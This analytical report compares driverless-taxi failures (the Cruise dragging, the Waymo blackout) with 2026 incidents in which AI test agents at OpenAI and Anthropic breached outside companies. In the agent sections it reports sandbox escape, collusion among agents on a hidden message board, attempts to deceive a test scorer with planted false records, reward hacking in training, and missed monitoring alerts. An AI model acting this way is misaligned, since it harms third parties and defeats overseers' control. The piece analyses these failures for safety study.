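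The report warned readers not to treat the critical reason as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault. If a driver takes an icy, unlit bend too fast and slides into a tree, the last failure is the driver's choice of speed, though grit on the road or a street lamp might have prevented the crash just as well. Because drivers act last, a search for the last failure will usually lead to something the driver did.

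The 94 per cent figure is also a share of crashes, so it does not measure how often people crash. It could still be 94 per cent if people drove ten times as safely. If software drove every car, a software error would be the last failure in most crashes, even if there were only a few crashes a year.

IIHS researchers estimated in 2020 that automated cars would avoid only about a third of crashes if they merely saw better than people and never got drunk or sleepy, so removing the driver would not necessarily remove 94 per cent of crashes. Most of the others involved choices, such as driving too fast, or mistakes in predicting what someone else would do. An automated car avoids these only if its designers make it cautious and it predicts other people's actions well, and it can also make errors of its own. Waymo programs its cars to keep to the speed limit, which may help explain why its measured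 reductions in crashes are much larger than a third.

The 94 per cent figure shows that drivers make the final mistake in a great many crashes even though they could be hurt themselves. Every driver in the survey faced that danger, so the survey cannot show how many other mistakes the danger prevented.

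## Driverless taxis in situations their software did not foresee

Waymo's low crash rate reflects mostly ordinary driving, so it is less informative about rare situations that nobody prepared the software for. Two incidents in San Francisco show what can happen in such situations. In October 2023 a taxi run by Cruise dragged an injured woman along the street. In December 2025 a power cut left Waymo's taxis stopped in junctions and traffic lanes across the city.

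### The collision at Fifth and Market

Shortly before 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. The light turned green and both set off. A woman then entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the taxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's, because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her, and she fell into the path of the taxi.

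Koopman (2024) reconstructed the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultants Exponent. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, advised readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. The table gives times relative to the moment the taxi hit the woman.

| Time (seconds) | Event | Taxi's speed (mph) |
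|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the taxi's lane | 13.5 |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The software orders braking and steering | 19.1 |
| 0 | The taxi hits her | 18.6 |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The taxi moves off again, dragging her | up to 7.7 |
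| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good | 0 |

The software's first doubtful decision was to keep accelerating while the pedestrian was in the taxi's lane. A learned part of the program correctly predicted that she would be gone by the time the taxi arrived. But the taxi more than doubled its speed in those 2.6 seconds, which left less time to deal with the unexpected. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and Koopman thought the taxi might have broken it.

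Nearly five seconds before the taxi hit her, the software had predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for the possibility that the two might collide. After the Nissan hit her, the software tracked her only intermittently and then lost her, and the taxi gently accelerated again. It finally braked because an unidentified object was in the road. Cruise had programmed its cars to treat such an object as a possible person, but the taxi braked too late to avoid hitting her.

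Exponent calculated that the taxi could have avoided her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. A rough check supports this. At 18.4 miles an hour, a car covers 27 feet a second and needs about 14 feet to stop under hard braking. That left about 7 feet, or about a quarter of a second, for the software to react and the brakes to engage, but the software took about half a second just to command braking.

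The taxi then made her injuries much worse by mistakenly pulling over instead of staying put. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision the software did one or the other, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Here it pulled over because it had classified a frontal impact as a side impact. The woman was so close that the taxi's body largely hid her from the lidar. According to Cruise, a map error also contributed, because the software did not recognise that the taxi was already in the outermost lane.

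The taxi stood still for about a twentieth of a second, then moved off and dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet. A camera on its left side had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person. Her body made a front wheel spin, which the software treated as a fault in the car's movement, so it slowed the taxi to a stop. Without that response the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) records that she survived with severe injuries.

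Exponent found no failure of hardware or software. In Turing's terms the taxi made a series of errors of conclusion.

### The human driver beside it

The Nissan's driver hit the woman without braking first, braked hard only about 1.8 seconds later, and then fled. The taxi stayed at the scene, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Woman hospitalized after a car hits her and a self-driving vehicle pins* (2023). Cruise later said it had helped the police identify the Nissan, according to CBS News.

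The collision would not have happened without the Nissan. Koopman accepted this but thought it a poor defence of the taxi, because other people's mistakes are a normal part of driving. Some of Cruise's staff called the sequence of events an "insane hypothetical". A driverless car still has to respond reasonably to such events, even if they may have seemed that unlikely beforehand.

A careful person in the taxi's place might have done better, though probably by acting earlier rather than by reacting faster. The impact came 0.78 seconds after the woman entered the lane, and most people need longer than that to see a hazard and press the brake. Exponent thought that at least some drivers would have braked or swerved in such a situation. It also acknowledged that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

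The human driver that night, in the Nissan, drove on. The comparison therefore depends on whether "a human driver" means the careful one in Exponent's analysis or the one in the Nissan. The taxi did worse than the careful driver. The comparison with the Nissan's driver is mixed, because the taxi braked before the impact and stayed where the police could find it, but also drove with a person underneath.

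### Remote staff and regulators

Cruise's remote assistance contractors in Arizona were connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. The case closely fits Wiener's worry that machines act before people can understand them, since no remote worker can intervene in a twentieth of a second.

The investigators could not establish exactly what the contractors saw, according to Fortune (2024). Koopman concluded that the contractors seemed to know almost at once that the taxi had dragged the woman. Yet twenty minutes after the crash, Cruise's incident team in San Francisco recorded a minor collision, and more than an hour and a half passed before it raised the rating to the most serious level. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors had done so.

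By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, but the company met several regulators that day without pointing it out. On 24 October, California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) withdrew Cruise's permit to deploy driverless cars. The law firm found no proof that Cruise meant to deceive anyone, and reported that poor internet connections had probably prevented officials in three meetings from seeing the whole video clearly.

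Koopman recommended that a car involved in a collision wait briefly for remote assistance before moving again. He suspected that Cruise had avoided such a rule partly because people had criticised its stranded cars for blocking traffic. The rule would probably have spared the woman the second part of her injuries. But it works only if a remote assistant is free to answer, and two years later Waymo's taxis had to wait for answers during a blackout.

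### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco on a Saturday shortly before Christmas. At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark at major junctions, and people posted videos of Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights. The company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo had introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its operations, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time, requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting in the road for replies added to the congestion.

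The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 Waymo taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases someone had to retrieve a car by hand, and the city's emergency workers moved at least two themselves. At least three cars got in the way of the emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

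An article on the website LightSource puts Waymo's San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars, fewer than the city's total of 1,500. Unless that estimate was too low, the city's total must count stoppages rather than cars, with some cars stalling more than once.

Waymo says its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That figure and the count of stoppages can both be true, since a car may pass several dark signals and then stall at the next. If every stoppage happened at a dark signal and the 7,000 excluded these, cars would have stalled at more than one in six of the dark signals they reached. The real proportion was probably lower, because some cars stalled in traffic lanes away from a junction. Neither figure shows how long the cars stood still, which matters most to an ambulance stuck behind one.

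Human drivers had trouble too. Waymo blamed the city's gridlock mainly on the size of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights, and police officers had to direct traffic by hand. Nobody has published a count of human drivers who froze or blocked a junction, so their rate can't be compared with Waymo's. A human driver at a dark signal can decide to go, though, without waiting for someone in an office to reply.

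### Why the queue grew so fast

A queue for remote help grows whenever requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. If n cars are driving, each sends r requests an hour, and each of s staff can answer m an hour, the queue grows when

n · r > s · m.

Suppose 1,000 cars each send one request every ten hours, and ten staff spend three minutes on each request. The staff receive 100 requests an hour and can answer 200. In a blackout, each moving car might send two requests an hour, for a total of up to 2,000. After ten minutes, about 250 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait more than an hour.

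A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing when only 100 cars are still moving. Those 100 cars send 200 requests an hour, which is as many as the staff can answer. The other 900 are standing still. Doubling the staff would leave 800 standing. Cutting the requests to one per car every five hours would clear the queue without extra staff.

These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car, but they suggest why the company chose to reduce the number of requests. It announced a fleet-wide update that would give cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. Smart Cities Dive reports that Waymo was rolling it out on 5 January 2026.

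Before Waymo published its own explanation, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, considered several in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. He suggested that the power cut might have disabled wireless communication, or that the cars might have rejected everything the remote staff proposed. His third suggestion came closest to Waymo's account. He had noticed that companies in the industry were poor at sorting and assigning requests when too many arrived, which can make delays longer than a shortage of staff would alone. Photographs also showed Waymo's cars blocking each other. Answering requests in the order they arrive may not help then, because the car whose request came first cannot move until someone frees the one in front.

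Smith also questioned whether a car that stops in a traffic lane to wait for help deserves its official "level 4" classification. A level 4 system must be able to reach a reasonably safe state without a person taking over, while a "level 3" system depends on a person as a fallback. Smith argued that level 3 may be more accurate for a car that pauses in the road where a human driver would not.

### The March 2026 hearing

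San Francisco's supervisors, the city's legislators, questioned Waymo on 2 March 2026. According to SFCTA's summary, the company apologised for the disruption and said that the surge in requests had slowed its replies both to its cars and on its phone line for emergency workers. One reply took almost an hour.

Waymo said it had adjusted its driving software, trained the people who answer the emergency line, and begun to put urgent problems first. It agreed with city officials that it relied too much on emergency workers to move its disabled cars. But its representatives would not say how long cars had blocked traffic or when the company would have more capacity to respond.

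Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether remote staff could keep up with requests from cars in a larger emergency. An earthquake could cut power and mobile networks at the same time, leaving cars unable to reach remote staff. Smith called for plans that allow for lost communications and overwhelmed remote staff, and the supervisors asked Waymo to work with the city on a similar plan.

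California's later freeway ban covered all of Waymo's cars in the state, although most had presumably never driven into a freeway construction zone. Regulators had little reason to judge each car separately because they all ran much the same software.

### One flaw in many copies

The blackout was a common-mode failure, like the alarm software that makes a whole town late on the same morning. Suppose a city has 1,500 human drivers, each with a one in 1,000 chance of freezing at the wheel on any given night, independently of the others. The average number who freeze is

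1,500 × 1/1,000 = 1.5 a night.

No driver freezes on about one night in five, and one or two freeze on more than half of all nights. Ten or more would freeze on the same night only about once in 700 years.

If 1,500 driverless taxis share a program, a single flaw can freeze all of them at once. If the chance of this is one in 1,000 on any night, an average of 1.5 cars would freeze per night, the same as if each car independently had a one in 1,000 chance of freezing. But with the shared flaw, no cars would freeze on 999 nights out of 1,000, and all 1,500 would freeze together about once every three years.

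If a crew needs half an hour to clear one stalled car, it can clear those of the human drivers on a typical night in an hour or less. Clearing 1,500 cars would take the same crew 750 hours, or about a month working day and night. Meanwhile, the stalled cars would block the crew's route as well as everyone else's.

Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers often describe the mixture with β, the share of failures that come from a common cause. If each car fails with probability p on a given night, the chance that they all fail together is roughly β · p. With p at one in 1,000 and β at one tenth, the whole fleet would freeze once in 10,000 nights, or about every 27 years. Testing one car, however thoroughly, gives an estimate of p but not of β.

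A shared flaw stops a whole fleet only if something triggers it in many places at once. Cruise's recall covered 950 copies of the faulty software, but only one taxi had a woman thrown in front of it that night, so the consequences were grave but confined to one street. In the blackout, the trigger was present across nearly a third of the city. The cars also depended on the same remote staff for confirmation, so even taxis with different software would have got stuck if they had all relied on that group.

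Human drivers are not fully independent either. Ice, fog or a public holiday can raise the accident risk for thousands of them on the same night, and everyone in that part of the city faced the dark signals. But human drivers differ in experience, caution and knowledge of the streets, so they are unlikely to all make the same mistake when they face the same problem.

### One correction for every copy

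As with the Airbus A320, one correction can repair every copy of a taxi's software. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover about 35 million miles a year. It would then have anywhere from one such collision every three years to three or four a year, all of which a working correction would prevent.

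If only the car in the collision learned from it, the other 949 would carry on as before, and the fleet's risk would fall by about 0.1 per cent. Human drivers learn in a way closer to this, although societies do spread lessons through driving tests, laws and changes to roads, usually over years and never to everyone.

Cruise said that the taxi would have stayed still after hitting the woman if it had been running the new software. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023) records that the company had already updated its human-supervised test cars and would repair the driverless cars before they returned to service. Cruise issued another software recall in August 2024 because its cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) lists 1,194 affected vehicles and a completion rate of 100 per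 cent.

Completion means that every car received the update, not that the update works. By the same calculation that applies to fatal crashes, a fleet would need to drive about 30 million miles without a repeat to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate had fallen below one in 10 million miles. Cruise's fleet never drove that far with the update. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the federal investigation that January after noting that the company had ceased operations and none of its software was running on public roads. The evidence that the repair works therefore comes mainly from Cruise's own analysis.

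Finding the fault also took time. Cruise needed about three weeks of simulations and old driving data to estimate how often the collision could recur, and it kept its driverless fleet running until 26 October, two days after California suspended its permit. Its cars in other states had the same flaw throughout those weeks. A fast update helps only after the company has understood the problem, and cars that keep driving before the update can repeat the failure.

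A correction may also remove a useful precaution. Waymo's confirmations caused the jam, but they were meant to catch cars that had misjudged a junction. Using fewer of them makes the fleet less likely to overwhelm its remote staff but more dependent on the software being right. A car that enters a dark junction at the wrong moment could hurt someone, which is worse than delaying most traffic, but perhaps not worse than delaying an ambulance with a patient inside.

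In a crisis, people can spread a fault while trying to repair it, as the trading firm Knight Capital did on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of the firm's eight servers. On that server, a reused setting activated a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 engineers had moved the function that counted the shares filled and never retested the program, so it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, and Knight eventually lost over 460 million dollars. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them because the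 firm had not designed them as alerts. Senior staff saw huge holdings building up in one account but could not quickly tell where they came from. While looking for the cause, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began to run the old program too.

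## AI agents that acted outside their tests in 2026

Much of a driverless taxi's software is learned, but it can only drive. An AI agent can take a much wider range of actions because it is a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, that can run commands on a computer. It writes a command, reads the result and writes the next one, sometimes for days. In July 2026 two leading AI developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that agents they were testing had broken into outside organisations' computers.

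### Behaviour without a list of rules

After the Tornado shootdown, the British inquiry could object that one of the two conditions in the Patriot's program was too broad. After Qantas Flight 72, investigators could point to the step in the filter that let the second spike through. A language model contains no such conditions or steps. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output scores well, and no single weight stands for a rule such as "stay inside the test". Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, but they learn about its behaviour mainly by running it.

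Chance also enters on purpose. A model builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It gives every possible next token a score z, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T), summed over every token j.

T is a setting called the temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the program picks the first 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent of the time at 0.5. At zero, the formula no longer applies, and the program takes the token with the highest score. This removes the element of chance, so the same question should always get the same answer.

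### The same question a thousand times

An AI model usually doesn't give the same answer each time it receives the same request. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes an experiment from September 2025 in which a model with 235 billion weights received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. With the temperature set to zero and each answer 1,000 tokens long, the model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

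All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City". Once the answers differ, the model is continuing from different text, so later parts can differ even more.

The cause was rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so adding them in a different order can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,230 + 4 rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again gives 1,230. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 rounds to 1,240. When two tokens have almost equal scores, this difference can change which one ranks first.

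The order of the additions varied because a server handles requests in batches and splits up the additions differently depending on the size of the batch, which depends on how many other people are using the service. Many engineers had assumed that it varied because thousands of small processors finish their work at unpredictable moments, but Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a chip with such processors and got exactly the same result every time. The server is deterministic if its input includes everybody's requests, but a single user sees only one of them. Ladkin and colleagues had described the same practical difficulty with clocks and databases.

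The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how a second team built the same remedy into SGLang, a program for running language models.

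The remedy makes a model give the same answer to the same question, but its answer to a new question is as hard to predict as before, even if only one word has changed. An agent's behaviour is harder to repeat because part of its input comes from websites, files and other agents.

Repeatability is most useful after something has gone wrong, since investigators can replay the run and change one thing at a time. They could not do this with the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it.

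### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. Each of the test's 898 tasks names one flaw in a practice target, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a piece of secret text, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, environments meant to be closed off from each other and from the internet, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

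On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of these agents. The next day, agents started leaving messages for each other on a shared internal service. About 1,200 of them eventually used the main message board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they got into parts of the company's live systems, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI reported in August that the incident had not affected its own customers' data.

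About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale. The 1,200 agents involved were a small minority of those in the test, but once the attack was under way, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in. They ran on nearly identical models and, unlike driverless taxis with a common-mode failure, shared every discovery with each other.

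People had weeks to intervene. Agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents used the shared service so heavily that it went offline. OpenAI rebuilt the service, closed the weakness it had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

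OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the messages between agents. As Wiener described, people able to stop a machine may not know that it needs stopping. The other obstacle he described was lack of time, as with the Cruise taxi in San Francisco, whose remote staff had a twentieth of a second to respond.

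### What the agents were looking for

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the evidence, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at the company and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on 26 August. They had the messages from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's actions and the reasoning it wrote out before acting. Claims about what an agent "believed" or "wanted" are inferences from this text and from what the agent did next.

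The agents seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was marked. Within hours they had worked out how to produce any flag without doing the task. They had also read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the permitted flaw. After that, they worked mostly on finding a way round that check. They attacked Hugging Face hoping that its systems held information about the scorer.

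Wijk and colleagues had software classify the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack. An agent could give several.

| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
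| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason in about 60 of the 100 cases, and solutions or other agents' records were the main reason in about 30. OpenAI emphasizes the second group and describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding solutions online. The researchers had no time to check the classifications closely, so the shares are uncertain. On either account, the agents were trying to pass by means the test did not allow.

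Hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems partly because they mistakenly believed the test would check how they had obtained their flags. As far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

Many agents noted in their reasoning that the attack lay outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." One agent refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email a stranger for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. Between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

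Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing. Agents coordinating the work recruited others that had little time left, and asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own results but show the rest something about the scorer. In at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had planted false records of commands as small trials of a way to deceive the scorer. The researchers found very little reasoning about deceiving people.

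The inquiry had serious limits. The transcripts were so long that the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. They found that it made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what determined its actions. OpenAI chose the period under review and could remove confidential details, although the researchers state that it made no other undisclosed removals that were important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI.

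### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's first announcement, on 21 July, prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that the company's Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of the runs, about one in 23,500. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the access.

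Each agent had instructions to find a flag in a simulated network. The network was supposed to have no internet access, but it was connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the tests. In four of the six runs, the imaginary target company had the same name as a real website, and the agents broke into the real company. In another run, an agent published harmful code in a public software library. The code stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

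### An open environment, or a goal pursued by unintended means

Incidents like these have two possible explanations. The agent may have encountered a situation nobody had planned for, as in the original argument about programmed machines. Or it may have pursued its goal by means its makers had tried to rule out.

Most of the evidence from Anthropic fits the first. The connection was open, so the agents did not have to break out of anything, and they used only basic techniques. They had been told that everything around them was a simulation, and real companies looked like part of it. The reverse happened at NORAD in 1979, when a simulation on live screens looked like a real attack. One of the three models, an unreleased research version, stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

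The other two models fit less well. In all four runs that breached the first company, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised at some point that the system was real but continued. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet it had reached was simulated. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. That is reasonable for how they began, but Opus 4.7 continued even after recognising that the system was real.

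The evidence from OpenAI mostly supports the second explanation. The isolation was deliberate, and the agents got past it. Their instructions limited them to the flaw named in the task. They kept going for days, and many recorded that they were going beyond their task.

OpenAI also found earlier signs of this behaviour in training, where a model receives a reward for completing tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, which the website did not allow. It took control of the computer, changed the time and also received a reward. During one of the training runs for the research model, agents began to probe off-limits systems more often.

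The test conditions also contributed. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and its designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into with the named flaw. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI had not planned for agents that were stuck on impossible tasks, had days to spend on them and could find each other. However, an impossible task does not explain why an agent would attack a company that has nothing to do with the test.

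The original argument does not cover this second kind of behaviour because it assumes that machines meet unforeseen situations by accident, as when the radar at Thule detected the moon. In the formula for a program's failure rate, Σ p(i) · f(i), the probability p(i) of meeting each input then depends on the outside world. An agent that searches for a way round an obstacle changes those probabilities. It keeps trying until it meets a situation its makers did not guard against, so a gap too obscure to hit by accident can still matter.

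Sharing discoveries makes the search much more effective. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a gap. On average, 1.2 of them get through if they work separately. The chance that at least one finds the gap is

1 − 0.999^1200 = about 70 per cent.

If that agent tells all the others, the average number that can get through rises from 1.2 to about 840.

Wiener's warning about the purposes that people put into machines is closer to this problem than the five-step argument. Samuel's reply to Wiener implies that somebody must have put the behaviour in. In one sense OpenAI's training put it there by rewarding it, but nobody chose the behaviour or knew at the time how far it had spread.

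A failure rate for the agents that customers use cannot be calculated from either incident, because both companies had removed safeguards for the tests. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its agents were over 100 times less likely to attack off-limits systems when it restored the instructions and surrounding software of its public products. There is also no human benchmark, because nobody has given hundreds of human security testers the same impossible tasks and several days with the same hidden message board.

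### What the companies changed

OpenAI is restricting its research systems' internet access more tightly and adding separate layers of isolation so that one failure does not expose the whole environment. It has extended the automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning to the training and testing of its most advanced models. Staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, the company designed it after learning what to look for, so the claim is weak evidence that the monitoring would catch a different kind of incident.

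Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on outside partners, and suggested that telling a model which systems were off limits might have prevented the breaches. The company also temporarily halted training and made organisational changes, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a brief entry in an incident database with a machine-written summary.

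### Robots with learned control

The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic could damage only computer systems, but similar learned systems now control robots that work near people. Driverless taxis are the best documented of these robots.

There is too little public evidence to calculate an injury rate for robots in factories and homes. American employers must report deaths and serious injuries at work, but not how many hours their robots worked or whether the robots used machine learning. Companies' own trials mostly measure whether a robot finishes a job, which is little help in estimating how often it would hurt someone. For example, Physical Intelligence, an American company, reported in April 2025 that its robots could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes not used in their training, but often made mistakes.

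In a November 2025 lawsuit, the former head of product safety at Figure, which makes humanoid robots, alleged that its machines were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. The allegation does not describe an injury. Figure rejected his claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance.

Safety standards deal with learned control mostly by limiting its effects. The International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, its main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. The standard relies on measures such as guards, emergency stops and limits on speed and force, which can work regardless of how the software controls the robot. These measures suit a robot arm bolted to the floor better than a robot on two legs, which may fall on someone when an emergency stop cuts its power. In 2025 a separate group was drafting a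 standard for robots that have to keep their balance.

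## Whether having something to lose makes people safer

Guards and emergency stops restrain a robot from outside, whereas people are supposed to be restrained by their own stake in the outcome. Step 4 of the argument about programmed machines depends on that stake affecting how people behave. It could keep them attentive, make them stop when in doubt, help them learn to avoid what did harm before, or make them answerable to others afterwards. It may do some of these well and others badly, so each needs its own evidence.

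### Haugeland, Smith and Taleb

The American philosopher John Haugeland gave the view its best-known slogan in a 1979 essay, *Understanding Natural Language*, where he wrote that computers "don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of teaching notes from Lancaster University, describes one of his examples, in which a dog frightened a woman's pet rat and it ran up the leg of her jeans. She "very sheepishly" let her jeans down in public to free it. German has separate words for sheepish in the sense of simple, stupid and bashful, so to pick the right one, a translator has to recognise that the woman was embarrassed. Haugeland thought that understanding embarrassment requires a sense of self that shame or guilt could injure.

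Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, described the related intuition that a system cannot mean anything unless it has "a stake in what it was saying". He doubted it because, if people are a kind of computer, some computers already care about things. It would also be hard to dismiss a robot as unfeeling if it consistently acted sympathetic, disappointed or offended. He found a different objection more convincing, that computers would never even behave as if they had people's full range of common sense and values.

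That second objection is empirically testable, and language models now translate many stories like the one about the rat well. This is evidence against Haugeland's view of what translation requires, but it doesn't show whether the models understand embarrassment. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) defends him by interpreting "giving a damn" as care and the capacity to take responsibility, and argues that nothing can understand language without them.

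But Haugeland was writing about understanding, and step 4 is about safety. A car can brake for a pedestrian without understanding anything, and a person who understands a red light may still drive through it. Applying Haugeland's argument to safety requires the further premise that those who care act more safely.

Brian Cantwell Smith, who used the moon over Thule to explain the limits of correctness proofs, comes closer to supplying that premise in his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) quotes the book at length. Smith calls what computers do "reckoning", meaning the handling of representations without understanding what they represent. He reserves "judgment" for those who know the difference between appearance and reality and defer to the world when it does not match their picture of it.

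He gives the example of a computer that has to copy a file to the memory stick in its slot. Just before it does, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer copies the file to the wrong stick because it cannot distinguish "the stick in the slot" from the particular stick its user meant.

MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX had a similar weakness until Boeing made it compare two sensors. An engineer could likewise make the computer check the stick's serial number. Smith could rightly reply that a serial number is only another description, which a cleverer trickster could copy, but each check still removes some errors, and safety depends on how many are left.

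Judgment, as Smith uses the term, also differs from fear for oneself. In the summary of a talk at the Santa Fe Institute, he describes it as dispassionate thought grounded in ethical commitment. A person can give a damn without having "skin in the game", or the reverse, although Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* equates the two. Courts remove a judge who stands to gain or lose from a case because they expect a personal stake to spoil the judge's reasoning.

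Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, objects that Smith's conception is highly idealised and gives less guidance than he suggests on when to use AI. The same objection applies when comparing machines with human drivers. Many drivers fall short of Smith's standard in ordinary driving, so a machine that also falls short is not necessarily worse.

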